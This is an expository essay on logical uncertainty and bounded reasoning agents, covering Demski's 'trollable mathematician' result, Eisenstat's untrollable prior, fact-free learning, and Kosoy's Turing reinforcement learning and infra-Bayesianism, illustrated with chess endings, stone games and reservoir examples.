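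Leike and Hutter also measured how far such ideals are from being computable. Solomonoff's normalised prior, which adjusts the raw weights so that the probabilities of the next bit add up to 1, is limit computable, according to Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016). The best prior over arithmetic that Mercier and colleagues could find is at the same level. Mercier and colleagues consider this level useless to finite beings, but *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), also by Leike and Hutter, adopts it as the standard for any ideal of a perfect agent, because an ordinary computer can approximate whatever meets it. AIXI itself meets this standard only if its actions are allowed to be slightly worse than the best.

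So the uncomputability of the probabilities gives little support to the separate-theory view, but the reason for it gives more. Solomonoff induction is uncomputable because it considers every program as a hypothesis. An empirical reasoner can avoid this by considering fewer hypotheses, such as just two kinds of loaded dice, and can then obey every law of probability with a pocket calculator. Considering fewer hypotheses doesn't help with arithmetic, because the argument from Gödel's theorem shows that every prior that is certain of all the theorems is uncomputable. A computable prior has to leave out most of the language or allow doubts about theorems that haven't yet been proved.

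This conclusion about norms is stronger than the one supported by the example of the coin and the distant digit of π. The textbook laws were unreasonable there because calculating the digit takes too much computation, whereas no amount of computing power would let a reasoner obey them for arithmetic as a whole.

### A troll who shows only valid proofs

Suppose a reasoner starts out unsure of most theorems and conditions on each one when she sees a proof. This is the obvious proposal on the learning view, since it treats a proof like any other observation. Abram Demski explained in a set of hand-drawn slides, *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* (2018), how this can go wrong when a troll, who shows her only valid proofs, chooses which ones she sees.

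Let A be an unsettled sentence in which she has a credence of 1/2. The troll finds a sentence B such that A implies B, and such that her credence in B given A is only 1/2. Before she sees the proof, her credence in A consists of 1/4 for "A and B" and 1/4 for "A and not B". The proof eliminates "A and not B". What remains is 1/4 out of 3/4, so her credence in A falls to 1/3. The troll then repeats the trick with new sentences:

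| Proof shown | Credence in A before | Credence eliminated | Credence in A after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A implies B₁ | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| A implies B₂ | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/5 |
| A implies B₃ | 1/5 | 1/10 | 1/9 |

Each proof halves the odds of A, and after ten proofs her credence in A is 1/1025. Mathematicians sometimes react similarly. The axiom of choice, a principle about infinite collections, implies that you can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. Someone who finds that hard to believe may trust the axiom less after seeing the proof.

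The troll can always find a suitable sentence. Any theorem B is suitable if the reasoner's credence in B given A is at most 1/2, because every sentence implies every theorem. If there were no such B, her credence given A would be above 1/2 for every theorem and below 1/2 for every sentence that the axioms refute. A program that computed her credences could then separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which logicians have proved no program can do.

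Demski's earlier post, *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, proves that this works against any reasoner whose credences are computable, respect the rules for "and", "or" and "not", never give a theorem probability 0, and change by conditioning. Demski credits Scott Garrabrant with the main idea. The troll can also raise her credence in A by proving that "not A" implies various things. If A can be neither proved nor disproved from the axioms, the troll can drive her credence towards 0 and towards 1 in turn, forever. If A is eventually proved or disproved, the troll can still make her almost certain of the wrong answer first.

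The troll manages this by withholding proofs. Suppose that in the example her credence in B was also 1/2 given "not A". After the first proof her credence in A is 1/3. A proof that "not A" implies B, which the troll withholds, would return it to 1/2, because the two proofs together are equivalent to a proof of B, and B is no evidence for or against A.

### Modelling the source of the proofs

Selected evidence misleads people about ordinary facts too. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a clever arguer trying to sell you a box that may contain a diamond. The arguer must say only true things, but he can leave things out. He tells you that the box has a blue stamp, and that boxes with diamonds are more likely than empty ones to have a blue stamp.

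The usual defence is to consider how he chose what to tell you. Suppose he points out four features, each twice as likely on a box with a diamond as on one without. If the features are independent and you ignore how he chose them, the odds of a diamond rise by a factor of 16. But if he inspected hundreds of features and would have found four like these on any box, you were equally likely to hear about them whether or not the box holds a diamond, so your credence shouldn't change.

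Someone at MIRI suggested the same defence against the troll. A reasoner who expects a long run of proofs against A should hardly react when they arrive. Suppose her credence that the next proof would hold, given A and the earlier proofs, went 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on. The product of these numbers never falls below 0.89, so the troll could never reduce the odds of A by more than 11%.

*You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It* (Demski 2016) shows that this defence can't work for reasoners of this kind. Suppose a troll goes through all the theorems of arithmetic in some predictable order and proves that A implies each of them. The product of the reasoner's credences is then her credence, given A, that all these implications hold. Since A and the implications together yield every theorem, a product above zero would let a program draw a theory at random from her credences with a positive chance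 of getting one that is complete and consistent. No program can do that, even if it tosses coins, so the product must be zero. The troll therefore succeeds against every such reasoner with a simple method, even if she has far more computing power than he does.

The reasoner can protect herself only by proving the theorems before the troll does, since a proof of something she already knows has no effect. But Demski was less worried about trolls than about the reasoner's own theorem prover, which also finds proofs in some order. A bad order could mislead her even if no one intended it.

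### Eisenstat's prior

In January 2018, Demski reported in *An Untrollable Mathematician* that the mathematician Sam Eisenstat had found a solution. Eisenstat's prior comes from a random process that repeatedly draws sentences from a fixed probability distribution in which every sentence has a positive probability. The process keeps each sentence that doesn't contradict those it has already kept, judging only by the rules for "and", "or" and "not", and discards the others. It continues forever, and the prior probability of a sentence is the chance that the process ever keeps it.

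Demski had already studied a prior like this. Eisenstat's new idea was to interpret the sequence as the order in which the reasoner will learn sentences. When the reasoner sees a proof of S, she conditions on "S is the next sentence I learn" instead of just on S, so her prior includes a model of where the proofs come from.

This limits what the troll can do. Until the proofs so far settle A, there is always some chance that A will be drawn next, at least as large as its original probability of being drawn. If that probability is 0.01 for both A and "not A", her credence in A stays between 0.01 and 0.99. Each time the troll proves that A implies some B, he adds a way for A to turn out false, because "not B" could be drawn before A. But the drawing probabilities of all sentences sum to 1, so he eventually runs out of sentences that are likely to be drawn before A.

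For the same reason, each credence converges to a single value. This limit depends only on which sentences she eventually learns, not on their order. If she eventually learns every theorem of arithmetic, the limiting credences also satisfy the conditions that Mercier and colleagues set in 2026. This doesn't conflict with their result, because although a program can compute her credences to any accuracy at every finite stage, she isn't certain of all the theorems at any of those stages.

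The drawback is that her model of the source is false and she can't correct it. However many hand-picked proofs the troll shows her, she still expects the next sentence to be a random draw, like someone who is shown only blue blocks and never suspects that they were chosen. One commenter on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* called this escape from the troll "a bit cheaty". Another noticed that the guarantee is weak for most sentences. At most 100 sentences can have a drawing probability of 0.01 or more, and for all the others, the guarantee doesn't stop the troll from pushing her credence below 1% before it converges.

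The prior also makes it hard to learn from patterns. The rules for "and", "or" and "not" don't connect "100 is the sum of two primes" with "102 is the sum of two primes", so seeing many such cases proved gives her no good reason to expect the next one to hold. Demski still regarded logical induction, which also resists trolls but isn't exactly Bayesian, as the "gold standard".

In *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* (2018), the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor tried to add pattern learning. The method starts with randomly chosen programs that accept or reject lists of sentences within a time limit. A program drops out if it runs over time, rejects the sentences the reasoner has learned, or rejects both a sentence and its negation. The remaining programs determine which sentences the reasoner expects next, so she can learn, for example, that another program's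 output is trustworthy. But a good rule may eventually have to reject both a sentence and its negation, because the sentences accepted earlier were already inconsistent in a way no one had noticed. The reasoner therefore comes to expect that rules that have always held will stop holding, a problem Diffractor left open.

Eisenstat's result favours the learning view on methods. Conditioning on proofs failed when the reasoner ignored their source, and worked once the reasoner took it into account, as a statistician would with a sample. Empirical reasoning also faces the harder form of the problem, in which the reasoner has to learn about the source and the facts together. *The impossibility of rationally analyzing partisan news*, a reply to a later post by Demski, describes two camps of news sources whose reliability you don't know. If either camp convinces you, you'll find most of its sources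 believable and most of the other camp's unbelievable.

The reasoner's own theorem prover is a better example of something special to mathematics. An experimenter who chooses her own tests can't easily mislead herself, because she doesn't know the results in advance and records them whichever way they turn out. A theorem prover outputs only the implications it finds. A reasoner who conditions only on that output ignores the implications the prover searched for and didn't find, and there may be no stage at which she can count the search as having failed.

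### Whether a learner could ever exhaust mathematics

Kosoy defends the learning view, but she has also tried to formulate a sense in which mathematics is special. There seems to be more interesting structure to discover however much of it we learn. Gödel's theorem and the fact that no program can decide which programs halt make this plausible, but she doesn't think they fully capture it.

Kosoy's hypotheses are incomplete, so each one describes only some features of which programs give which outputs. A hypothesis is true if the actual outputs fit it. A refinement keeps everything in a hypothesis and adds more. Kosoy first considered the claim that every true hypothesis has a true refinement with at least one more bit of information. This is correct but uninteresting, because you can always run one more program and memorise its output.

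She then required the refinement to add infinitely many bits. For ordinary data this would be a nontrivial condition. For example, the nth bit of a sequence might depend only on how many times you can divide n evenly by 2. All the odd positions then share one bit, positions 2, 6, 10 and so on share another, and positions 4, 12, 20 and so on share a third. Each time you discover one of these shared bits, you learn infinitely many bits of the sequence, and if no program can compute the whole list of shared bits, you will never finish discovering them.

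For programs, the condition is still too easy to meet. There are infinitely many programs of the form "if 2 + 2 = 4, print 0; otherwise do something else", and a learner who understands "if" can predict the output of every one as soon as she memorises that 2 + 2 = 4. That one fact adds infinitely many bits, even though she has discovered no new structure.

Kosoy's current version of the condition is that every true hypothesis has a true refinement containing something you couldn't get by conditioning the original hypothesis on any finite number of observations. The programs that depend on 2 + 2 = 4 no longer count, because one observation is enough to predict them all. Kosoy thinks mathematics very probably satisfies this condition, but she hasn't proved it.

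If Kosoy is right, a learner could never finish mathematics by memorising facts and applying the patterns it already has, because it would always need new ones. That would make mathematics unusually demanding, but it wouldn't require a different kind of learning, and she states the whole conjecture in terms of hypotheses, observations and conditioning. The sequence of bits shows that ordinary data could also contain an endless supply of regularities. However, a physicist may still hope that her hypothesis class contains the true laws, while no computable learner can have a hypothesis class that contains the complete truth about programs.

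## Learning to play chess well from the rules alone

Chess has only finitely many positions, whereas mathematics may never run out of new patterns. The rules of chess determine how to play each position perfectly. In any position, either one player can force a win or both can force at least a draw. Someone who knows the rules therefore has all the information she needs and lacks only computing time. In 1950, Claude Shannon estimated that there are about 10^120 possible games. A computer that played through a trillion games a second would need about 10^108 seconds to finish, and the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old.

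With unlimited time, a player who knew only the rules of chess wouldn't have to learn anything else to play well. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) makes the same point about large AI models, which with infinite space and time could "brute-force through any task without any insight, even without any learning". The paper concludes that time is the key quantity to optimise in models that reason.

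A smaller game shows how a player can improve by thinking without examining every possibility. Two players take turns removing one, two or three stones from a pile, and whoever takes the last stone wins. If it's your turn and the pile has 1, 2 or 3 stones, you can win at once. With 4 stones you lose, because any move leaves your opponent 1, 2 or 3. With 5, 6 or 7 you can leave 4 and win, and with 8 you lose again. After working out the piles up to 20, you will probably guess that the losing piles are the multiples of 4. You then know what to do with a pile of 1,000,002 (take two) without playing the game through in your head. You generalised from examples, as you might after seeing many white swans, but you worked out these examples from the rules instead of observing them.

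### Learning without new facts

People also learn in this way about ordinary facts. In *Fact-Free Learning*, Aragones, Gilboa and colleagues (2005) imagine a conversation in which Ann fears that Russia might start a war against a Western country. Bob asks her to name wars between two democracies, and the paper treats the Russia of its day as one. Ann suggests England and the United States in 1812, Bob asks her to leave out colonial wars, and she can't think of another. She ends up less worried, although Bob has told her nothing new about any war. She had always sorted wars by date and place, never by type of government.

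Someone who has all the right categories can still miss a pattern, because there are so many combinations to check. Suppose an economist has data on 100 features of each country and wants the 13 that together best explain economic growth. There are about 7 × 10^15 ways to choose 13 features from 100. At ten million regressions a second, trying them all would take more than 22 years.

No known shortcut avoids this difficulty in general. Aragones and colleagues measure how well a set of variables explains the data by R², the share of the variation that a linear formula in those variables accounts for. They prove that, for any r above 0 and at most 1, deciding whether some set of k variables reaches an R² of at least r is NP-complete. A problem is NP-complete if you can check a proposed solution quickly, and if a fast method for finding solutions would give you a fast method for every other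 problem whose solutions you can check quickly. Nobody has found such a method, and if P ≠ NP there isn't one.

The proof rewrites another NP-complete problem as a regression. Given a set of items and a list of groups, the problem is to choose groups that together contain every item exactly once. With the items 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the groups {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {2, 3}, the first two groups work. In the regression, each item is a row of data, and each group is a variable that equals 1 for the items in the group and 0 for the others. The quantity to explain is 1 in every row. The variables for {1, 2} and {3, 4} add up to 1 in every row, so they explain the data perfectly.

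A regression could use half of one group and half of another, which the original problem doesn't allow. The proof prevents this by giving each group a dummy variable and an extra row in which only the group's variable and its dummy equal 1. The regression must produce 1 in that row too, so it must use at least one of the pair. If it may use only as many variables as there are groups, it must use exactly one from each pair, with a weight of 1. A perfect fit therefore exists only if the original problem has a solution. To cover targets below a perfect fit, the proof adds data that none of the variables can explain.

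Such a pattern is hard to find but easy to check once somebody points it out, which is why good ideas often look obvious afterwards. Aragones and colleagues give the example of putting wheels on a suitcase. They also distinguish regretting a decision because of something you learned later from regretting it because of a pattern you could have found in what you already knew. They expect the feeling of "I should have known" to be stronger in the second case.

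The theorem is about the hardest cases of a well-defined problem. If you want to choose only two or three variables, you can often try every combination, and Aragones and colleagues leave open how well a fast method could approximate the best choice. They don't claim that NP-completeness is the main reason people miss patterns, since people often don't think to look for them.

Ann's change of mind is impossible for an ideal Bayesian. Some economists have repaired the Bayesian model by giving people a prior over the results of computations they haven't done. Ann would start with some credence that democracies rarely fought each other in the wars she remembers, then treat the result of going through those wars as new information. Garber treated the case of Einstein and Mercury in much the same way. Aragones and colleagues consider this approach compatible with their own, but think theirs better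 explains why and when patterns are hard to find. They also call mathematics an entire discipline of fact-free learning. This fits the learning view, because it gives Ann and the mathematician the same problem.

### Reasoning as practice for acting

Demski argued in the online post *Do Sufficiently Advanced Agents Use Logic?* (2019) that a theory of bounded agents has to account for this kind of learning. He was answering Kosoy, who had told him that you can judge a hypothesis by how well it predicts the agent's observations, without considering logic. Demski replied that similar reasoning would make prediction unnecessary too.

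In reinforcement learning, the agent's ultimate goal is to earn reward. It tries actions, receives rewards and gradually shifts towards the actions that earn more. You could build such an agent by scoring whole strategies on the rewards they earn, without requiring them to predict anything, which researchers call model-free learning. A strategy can include a method of prediction if that would help it, so it is hard to say what you gain by also scoring predictions.

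Demski thinks a theory that stopped there would leave out a large part of intelligence, because agents can learn a lot by watching before they act. Suppose someone watches 100 chess games, each with 80 moves by the two players together. She wins and loses nothing, so a method that learns only from reward can't learn from these games. But if she tries to predict each move, she can check 8,000 predictions against what the players did. Predicting moves is a proxy task, one you practise because it helps with something else. It gives much more feedback than winning or losing does, and someone who gets good at it will probably play better.

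Demski argues that reasoning about computations is also a proxy task, as different from predicting observations as predicting is from winning. But an agent can get feedback on it without observing anything, by making up its own puzzles and working out the answers. He wouldn't limit the agent to puzzles that are sure to have an answer, since any such limit might exclude something useful. He thinks the agent should also practise on imaginary situations that resemble real ones.

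Demski appeals to what we would infer from an agent's success. If an agent had only watched others do something and then did it well on its first attempt, we would conclude that it had learned from watching. If it became good at chess soon after learning the rules, we would suspect that it had played out games in its head. DeepMind's program AlphaZero did this in 2017. It started from the rules and random moves, played millions of games against itself, and overtook one of the strongest existing chess programs within hours. But its designers set up the practice games, whereas Demski wants a theory in which an agent comes to practise like this because of how it thinks about the world in general.

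One reader of the post doubted that advanced agents would practise on puzzles, since they might instead prove limits on how badly their methods of reasoning can perform. Those agents would still be using logic, so the objection barely weakens the argument. A bigger weakness, which Demski acknowledged, is that practice might only give an agent a better prior over strategies. An agent whose designers happened to give it good chess strategies would play just as well without practising. Demski's argument makes it plausible that capable agents reason about computations, but it doesn't identify any guarantee that only such agents can meet.

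### What Kosoy would want from a theory

Kosoy replied that Demski was thinking about what happens inside an agent, while she wanted to know what the agent achieves. She argued that we can only speculate about how intelligent agents work, but we should be able to explain what makes an agent intelligent. Her usual answer is a regret bound, which refers to the agent's rewards, not its predictions or reasoning.

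Kosoy still uses prediction, but as a means of achieving a regret bound. Her proofs use posterior sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current credences, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, and then updates on what happened. With the loaded dice, someone whose credence in "high" is 0.36 would have a 36% chance of acting as though the die were high. This method needs hypotheses that predict the rolls, so there is a mathematical account of how predicting well leads to earning well. Kosoy knew of no similar account for logic, and said she would be very interested if someone proved her wrong.

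She also objected to starting from an agent that already knows the rules of chess, because it must have learned them from some sequence of experiences. In a comment on Lukas Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019), she wrote more generally that "realistic agents have to learn everything they know." In her view, a model of the world makes sense only together with an algorithm that could learn that kind of model. Ignoring learning may lead to philosophical questions that are poor starting points or make no sense.

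Demski agreed that you can't separate learning from deciding. But he distinguished having enough experience to learn the rules of chess from having enough to learn to play well. An agent that already knew a lot about the world could learn the rules from a short explanation and then improve by thinking. In the discussion under Finnveden's post, he described an agent that works out what to do in a situation it has never faced by reasoning about similar but "smaller" ones, as the stone player did with small piles.

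Kosoy's demand seems reasonable, and Demski's distinction still holds if we accept it. You can require an agent to learn the rules from experience and still ask how much more experience it needs before it plays well. A regret bound that counted only games played would be the same for an agent that thinks between games as for one that doesn't. Kosoy needed a setting in which an agent could also learn by computing, and she proposed one in the same exchange.

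### A learner attached to a computer

Her proposal, which she called Turing reinforcement learning, attaches a reinforcement learner to a computer. The agent can run any program on the computer for a limited time, and it observes the output as it does anything else. The name refers to the universal Turing machine, Alan Turing's mathematical model of a computer that can run any program.

The agent's prior includes the knowledge that a program gives consistent answers, so the agent wouldn't treat two runs of one program as two coin tosses. Kosoy allowed that the prior could include more about what programs mean, but she doubted that any remotely practical agent could start out able to prove theorems about them in formal arithmetic. The agent's hypotheses can be incomplete. For example, a hypothesis might specify only that some part of the world behaves like the output of a certain program.

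Kosoy expected the agent to manage its computing time better than an ordinary reinforcement learner. The designer of an ordinary learner has to exclude in advance any hypothesis that is too slow to use. An agent attached to a computer can consider a slow hypothesis and decide when running the program is worth the time. She called the idea half-baked and hadn't worked out the details. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, published four years later, contains a more formal version.

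### A slow program and a fast table

Kosoy illustrated the advantage with two programs that always give the same output, one short but slow and the other long but fast. Chess endings, the last stages of games, when only a few pieces are left, are a concrete example.

Suppose a club has a list of 1,000 endings, about half of which White can win by force. Each evening it draws one at random and gives you a minute to say whether White can force a win. It then announces the answer and pays you a dollar if you were right.

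Let P1 be a program that searches every line of play from the given position. It takes an hour per ending but is only 20 bits long, assuming the programming language already contains the rules of chess. Let P2 be a table of the correct answers to the 1,000 endings. Looking up an answer takes a moment, but the table is 1,000 bits long, one for each ending. Let H1 be the hypothesis that the club's answers match P1, and H2 the hypothesis that they match P2, both of which are true.

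You can learn H1 from few observations. Its prior weight is 2^-20, or about one in a million. Each announcement that matches P1 doubles the odds of H1 against the rival hypothesis that the club tosses a coin. After 20 evenings the odds are even, and after 30 they are about 1,000 to 1 in favour of H1. But knowing H1 doesn't help you win the dollar, since P1 takes an hour to run and you have a minute.

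Betting according to H2 would win you the dollar every time, but its prior weight is 2^-1000. To learn the table from the club's announcements alone, you have to wait until every ending has come up. If the endings are drawn at random, that takes about 7,500 evenings on average, or 20 years.

But you can use your computer's spare time to run P1 on the whole list and record the results, which takes 1,000 hours, or about 42 days. You then know the mathematical fact that the table and P1 agree, which Kosoy calls M. From H1 and M, you can infer that the club's answers match the table, although you have heard the answers to at most 42 of the 1,000 endings.

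The losses below are averages over the first 1,000 evenings, compared with someone who always knows the answer.

| What you do | Evenings until you know every answer | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Guess every time | Never | $500 |
| Remember the club's answers | About 7,500 | About $316 |
| Fill in the table with P1 | About 42 | At most $21 |

An ordinary learner restricted to programs that finish within a minute could do no better than the result in the middle row, because it would have to leave out H1. Your advantage comes from 1,000 runs of a program, which take computing time but no extra evenings at the club.

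Kosoy thought she could turn this story into a precise requirement. Let M be any purely mathematical hypothesis and H any hypothesis about the physical world. An agent should learn to act well on M and H together, given enough program runs relative to the complexity of M and enough observations relative to the complexity of H. This is a regret bound with separate allowances for computation and observation, and it captures much of what Demski wanted from the chess example. In 2019 the bound was an unproven proposal.

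M is unusually easy to learn because the club's list is short. Chess as a whole has more than 10^40 positions, far too many for a table, so a player needs a quick rule that gives good answers in positions she has never analysed. Chess programs traditionally used a weighted sum of features, such as nine points for a queen and five for a rook. To find the best 13 features out of 100 from a set of solved positions, she would face the same search as the economist, through 7 × 10^15 combinations. She can estimate from the complexity of M roughly how many solved positions she needs, but not how long it will take to find a rule that fits them. She can use computing time in place of observations, but she may need an enormous amount of it.

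### Whether the agent also needs proofs

By the end of the exchange, Demski and Kosoy agreed on much. Demski explained that an agent could test its ways of reasoning on programs it can run, and so get better at judging those too slow to run. He didn't want agents to use logic just to get answers about the slow programs. Kosoy thought the idea had merit and that her proposal, Turing reinforcement learning, could represent it. Demski agreed that it would capture some of the idea. Both said that logical induction had moved them away from Bayesian agents with complete models of the world and towards incomplete hypotheses, though Kosoy didn't think logic was the important part of it.

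Kosoy and Demski still disagreed about whether formal logic belongs in the theory. One argument for including it is that an agent can run a program for only a limited time, so it might need logic to prove things about what the program would do after that. Kosoy doubted that this would lead to anything practical that a simpler approach without logic couldn't provide. Demski wanted to explain how people estimate the probability that an unproved sentence of arithmetic is true. He accepted that they don't use logical induction to do this, but he valued it as a definition of doing it well.

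Demski suspected that Kosoy had a fairly fixed notion of regret and was looking for ways to keep regret low, while he was looking for a notion that captured what he wanted to understand. Kosoy denied this and said she did both. The difference still affects what counts as a mistake. Someone who has known the rules of chess for a year and never thought about them has made a mistake, in the "I should have known" sense, even if they never play a game. Under a regret bound on rewards, this counts as a mistake only if it lowers their reward.

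In the stone game, every move from a multiple of 4 leaves a pile that isn't one, and the other player can always remove enough stones to restore a multiple of 4. This proves your guess for every pile, including those too large for any computer to work through. But someone who only guessed the pattern would make the same moves, so the proof doesn't improve play here. Proof would help if the pattern eventually failed, as Pólya's conjecture does, and the agent had to act on one of the exceptions. Even then, Kosoy's agent could run a proof checker and learn from experience that the claims the checker accepts turn out to be true. Proofs would be a useful tool that the agent discovers, and the theory wouldn't have to include them.

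That answer relies on the agent being able to compare accepted claims with results it can observe. *Learning and logic*, an article on Arbital, a website about mathematics and AI, considers learners that have no such check, such as one asked to find the mass of the Higgs boson when we can't tell whether it has succeeded. The article treats reasoning about logic as one of the simplest examples of this problem, because the goal can be stated precisely. Chess contains such a question too. The rules determine whether White can force a win from the starting position, but no program we could run in practice is likely to settle it. Demski's kind of theory would specify how confident a player should be that White can force a win, whereas Kosoy would first ask how knowing the answer could help the player win a game.

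## Planning with a model too costly to evaluate

Suppose you manage a reservoir and have to decide tonight whether to open its gates. You have a program, F, that takes this week's weather measurements and prints 1 if the dam will overflow tomorrow and 0 if it won't. You trust F completely, but it takes a week to run, and more measurements wouldn't help.

Here you have to act on a model that you can state exactly but can't evaluate, whereas in the chess club you could run the slow program in your spare time and use the results later. Kosoy's proposal for agents in this position has two parts. The first is infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to learn and make decisions using hypotheses that describe only part of the world. The second is to give the agent a computer so that it can learn about programs by running them. She calls such an agent metacognitive.

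### Hypotheses that leave things out

Suppose you see one bit each morning and consider two hypotheses, one that every bit is a 1 with probability 0.9 and the other that every bit is a fair coin toss. In fact, the bit is a 1 nine times in ten on even-numbered days and one time in ten on odd-numbered days.

After 20 typical days you have seen nine 1s on the even days and one on the odd days. The first hypothesis gave this sequence a probability of 0.9^10 × 0.1^10 and the second gave it 0.5^20, so your odds shift towards the second by a factor of about 27,000. You end up almost certain that the bits are coin tosses, and you predict the even days badly from then on, although the first hypothesis was right about them. When no hypothesis is completely true, mistakes about the part of the world you can't model ruin your beliefs about the part you can, which Kosoy described in her AXRP interview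 as the real problem with Bayesian learning.

The incomplete hypothesis "on even days the bit is a 1 with probability 0.9" avoids this by covering only the even days. Many probability distributions over sequences of bits satisfy it, one for every way the odd days might behave. Infra-Bayesianism represents the hypothesis as the set of all these distributions. This is a credal set, meaning it is convex (any mixture of two distributions in the set is also in the set) and closed (it includes its limiting cases).

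Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast, asked what you would lose by averaging over the set. The average is a single distribution, which might treat the bits on odd days as fair coin tosses. If a third of those bits are actually 1s, the average is wrong and the usual Bayesian guarantees no longer apply. The credal set still contains the true distribution, so any guarantee that holds for every distribution in the set holds for the true one.

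### Choosing by the worst case

An action's expected reward may differ across the distributions in a credal set. An infra-Bayesian agent picks the action whose lowest expected reward is highest.

Suppose programs A and B each print 0 or 1. You haven't run either, but you have worked out from their code that at least one prints 1. You can take a ticket that pays a dollar if A prints 1, the same ticket for B, half of each ticket, or 40 cents in cash.

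| Choice | Only A prints 1 | Only B prints 1 | Both print 1 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket on A | $1 | $0 | $1 | $0 |
| Ticket on B | $0 | $1 | $1 | $0 |
| Half a ticket on each | $0.50 | $0.50 | $1 | $0.50 |
| Cash | $0.40 | $0.40 | $0.40 | $0.40 |

Your credal set contains every probability distribution over the three middle columns. You take half a ticket on each program because that option has the best worst case. A Bayesian with a credence of 0.9 that A prints 1 would take the ticket on A, and would get nothing if A printed 0.

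The agent assumes the worst only about what its hypothesis leaves open, so the rule is less pessimistic than it may look. The agent also considers narrower hypotheses. If "A always prints 1" is one of them, and is true, a good learning guarantee requires the agent to find this out and start earning the full dollar. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, note that the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived the worst-case rule from natural axioms about preferences. Kosoy has conjectured that similar axioms pick out the rule for infra-Bayesianism too. You can also think of the rule as ordinary maximising in a game against an imaginary opponent, whom Kosoy calls Murphy.

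Regret needs a matching definition. In a bandit problem (the name comes from slot machines), a learner repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and collects a reward. Let V be the best worst-case reward that the true hypothesis guarantees in a single round, which is 50 cents for the tickets. Over T rounds,

regret = T × V − expected total reward.

Kosoy and Pathak compare the learner with someone who knows the true hypothesis but doesn't know how Murphy will choose what the hypothesis leaves open. Over 100 rounds with the tickets, that person can count on $50. A lucky guesser might make $100, but the learner doesn't have to match that.

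### Keeping to a plan after new information

The worst-case rule causes problems if you combine it with ordinary conditioning. Suppose a lamp will shine red with probability 1/3, and otherwise blue or green with unknown probabilities. You win a dollar if it shines green. Otherwise, someone tells you it isn't green, and you win a dollar if you correctly guess whether it is red or blue.

Before the lamp comes on, the best plan is to guess blue. You then win on blue or green, which has probability 2/3 whatever the proportions are. If you plan to guess red, you win on red or green, and your chance falls to 1/3 in the worst case, where green never happens.

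Now you hear that the lamp isn't green. If you condition every distribution in your set on this, the probability of red ranges from 1/3 to 1, and that of blue from 0 to 2/3. Red now has the better worst case, so you drop your plan, even though you made it for this situation.

Conditioning went wrong because it discarded the dollar you would have won on green. In the distributions where blue is unlikely, green was likely, so planning to guess blue was never as risky as it now looks. The remedy is to keep a record of what you would have earned in the cases that didn't happen. Let p be the probability of blue, so that green has probability 2/3 − p. After the news, you still count that last amount as an offset:

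- guessing red is worth 1/3 + (2/3 − p), which is 1/3 at worst;
- guessing blue is worth p + (2/3 − p), which is always 2/3.

You therefore guess blue, as you planned. In infra-Bayesianism, an a-measure combines the leftover probabilities with an offset, and an infradistribution is a suitable convex set of a-measures. A credal set is the special case in which the probabilities add up to 1 and every offset is zero. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) also identifies the offset as the difference between the theory and earlier work on credal sets. Gilboa and Schmeidler had already found an equivalent update rule, as Kosoy acknowledges, but they expressed it as an ordering of policies.

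None of this depends on the uncertainty being logical. The lamp and the morning bits are ordinary empirical examples, and two closed boxes could replace the two programs. Infra-Bayesianism therefore applies the same norms to logical and empirical uncertainty.

### Giving the agent a computer

You can sometimes do without this machinery for empirical questions, because your hypothesis class may contain the truth. But no computable hypothesis can correctly give the output of every program, so you need the machinery for beliefs about programs.

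A metacognitive agent is the later version of the learner attached to a computer. Kosoy dropped "reinforcement learning" from the name because it suggests that the agent can recover from any mistake, which she no longer wanted to assume.

Building one starts with a list of programs and the outputs each might have. Γ (gamma) is the set of all ways to assign outputs to these programs. With three programs that each print a single bit, Γ has eight members. Only one is true, but the agent starts with all eight as counterpossible worlds. You may exclude assignments that break some simple rule, as long as the remaining set is still easy to learn about. Programs that never halt get an output too, and a false entry does no harm because the agent will never see evidence about it.

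Next, the agent gets two interfaces, an external one for acting on the world and observing it, and an internal one for running programs.

Finally, the agent's beliefs connect the two. A hypothesis is a set of distributions over pairs, each consisting of an assignment in Γ and a course of events in the outside world. At the reservoir, your hypothesis might be that the dam overflows tomorrow exactly if F prints 1. This hypothesis doesn't assign a probability to F printing 1, but it lets you infer either fact from the other. If you see water pouring over the dam tomorrow, you learn F's output without running it.

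Kosoy assumes that running a program rarely does lasting damage. Code that exploits a hardware flaw is one exception, so she suggests randomly varying the exact code as a precaution. If the assumption holds, an agent that survives long enough can learn most of the facts about computations. It can't always learn as much about the outside world, because some experiments there do lasting damage, such as destroying the dam.

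### A prior inside quotation marks

So far the agent has beliefs about programs and separate beliefs about the world. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy suggests that it might be better to put all beliefs about the world "inside quotation". The agent would write its prior as a program that draws a possible world at random, and believe that the real world came from this program. It wouldn't have to know which worlds the program tends to draw.

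The world such a program samples depends on the outputs of other programs. Each assignment in Γ specifies those outputs, and so determines a probability distribution over worlds. A belief about computations therefore implies a belief about the world.

This lets an agent with little computing power hold a very rich model. Nobody can compute Solomonoff's prior, but "the world is a random draw from Solomonoff's prior" is a short hypothesis. If the world is computable, the agent can describe it exactly except for its uncertainty about computations. It recovers realizability for the world by moving everything it can't work out into Γ, where realizability was impossible anyway. A quoted prior thus turns much of the agent's uncertainty about the world into uncertainty about computations. The usual form of the learning view does the reverse, treating uncertainty about computations as one more case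 of uncertainty about the world.

The most direct use of a quoted prior is in planning. Suppose you set the gates every day for a month, with ten possible settings, and each day is either wet or dry. There are 20^30 possible histories, or about 10^39. Even if your prior gives the chance of rain after any one of them in a second, you couldn't examine them all. Some choices are also traps, which you can't undo. When traps are possible, even approximating the best policy for a prior is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. This is true even if the prior contains only a few simple, deterministic hypotheses.

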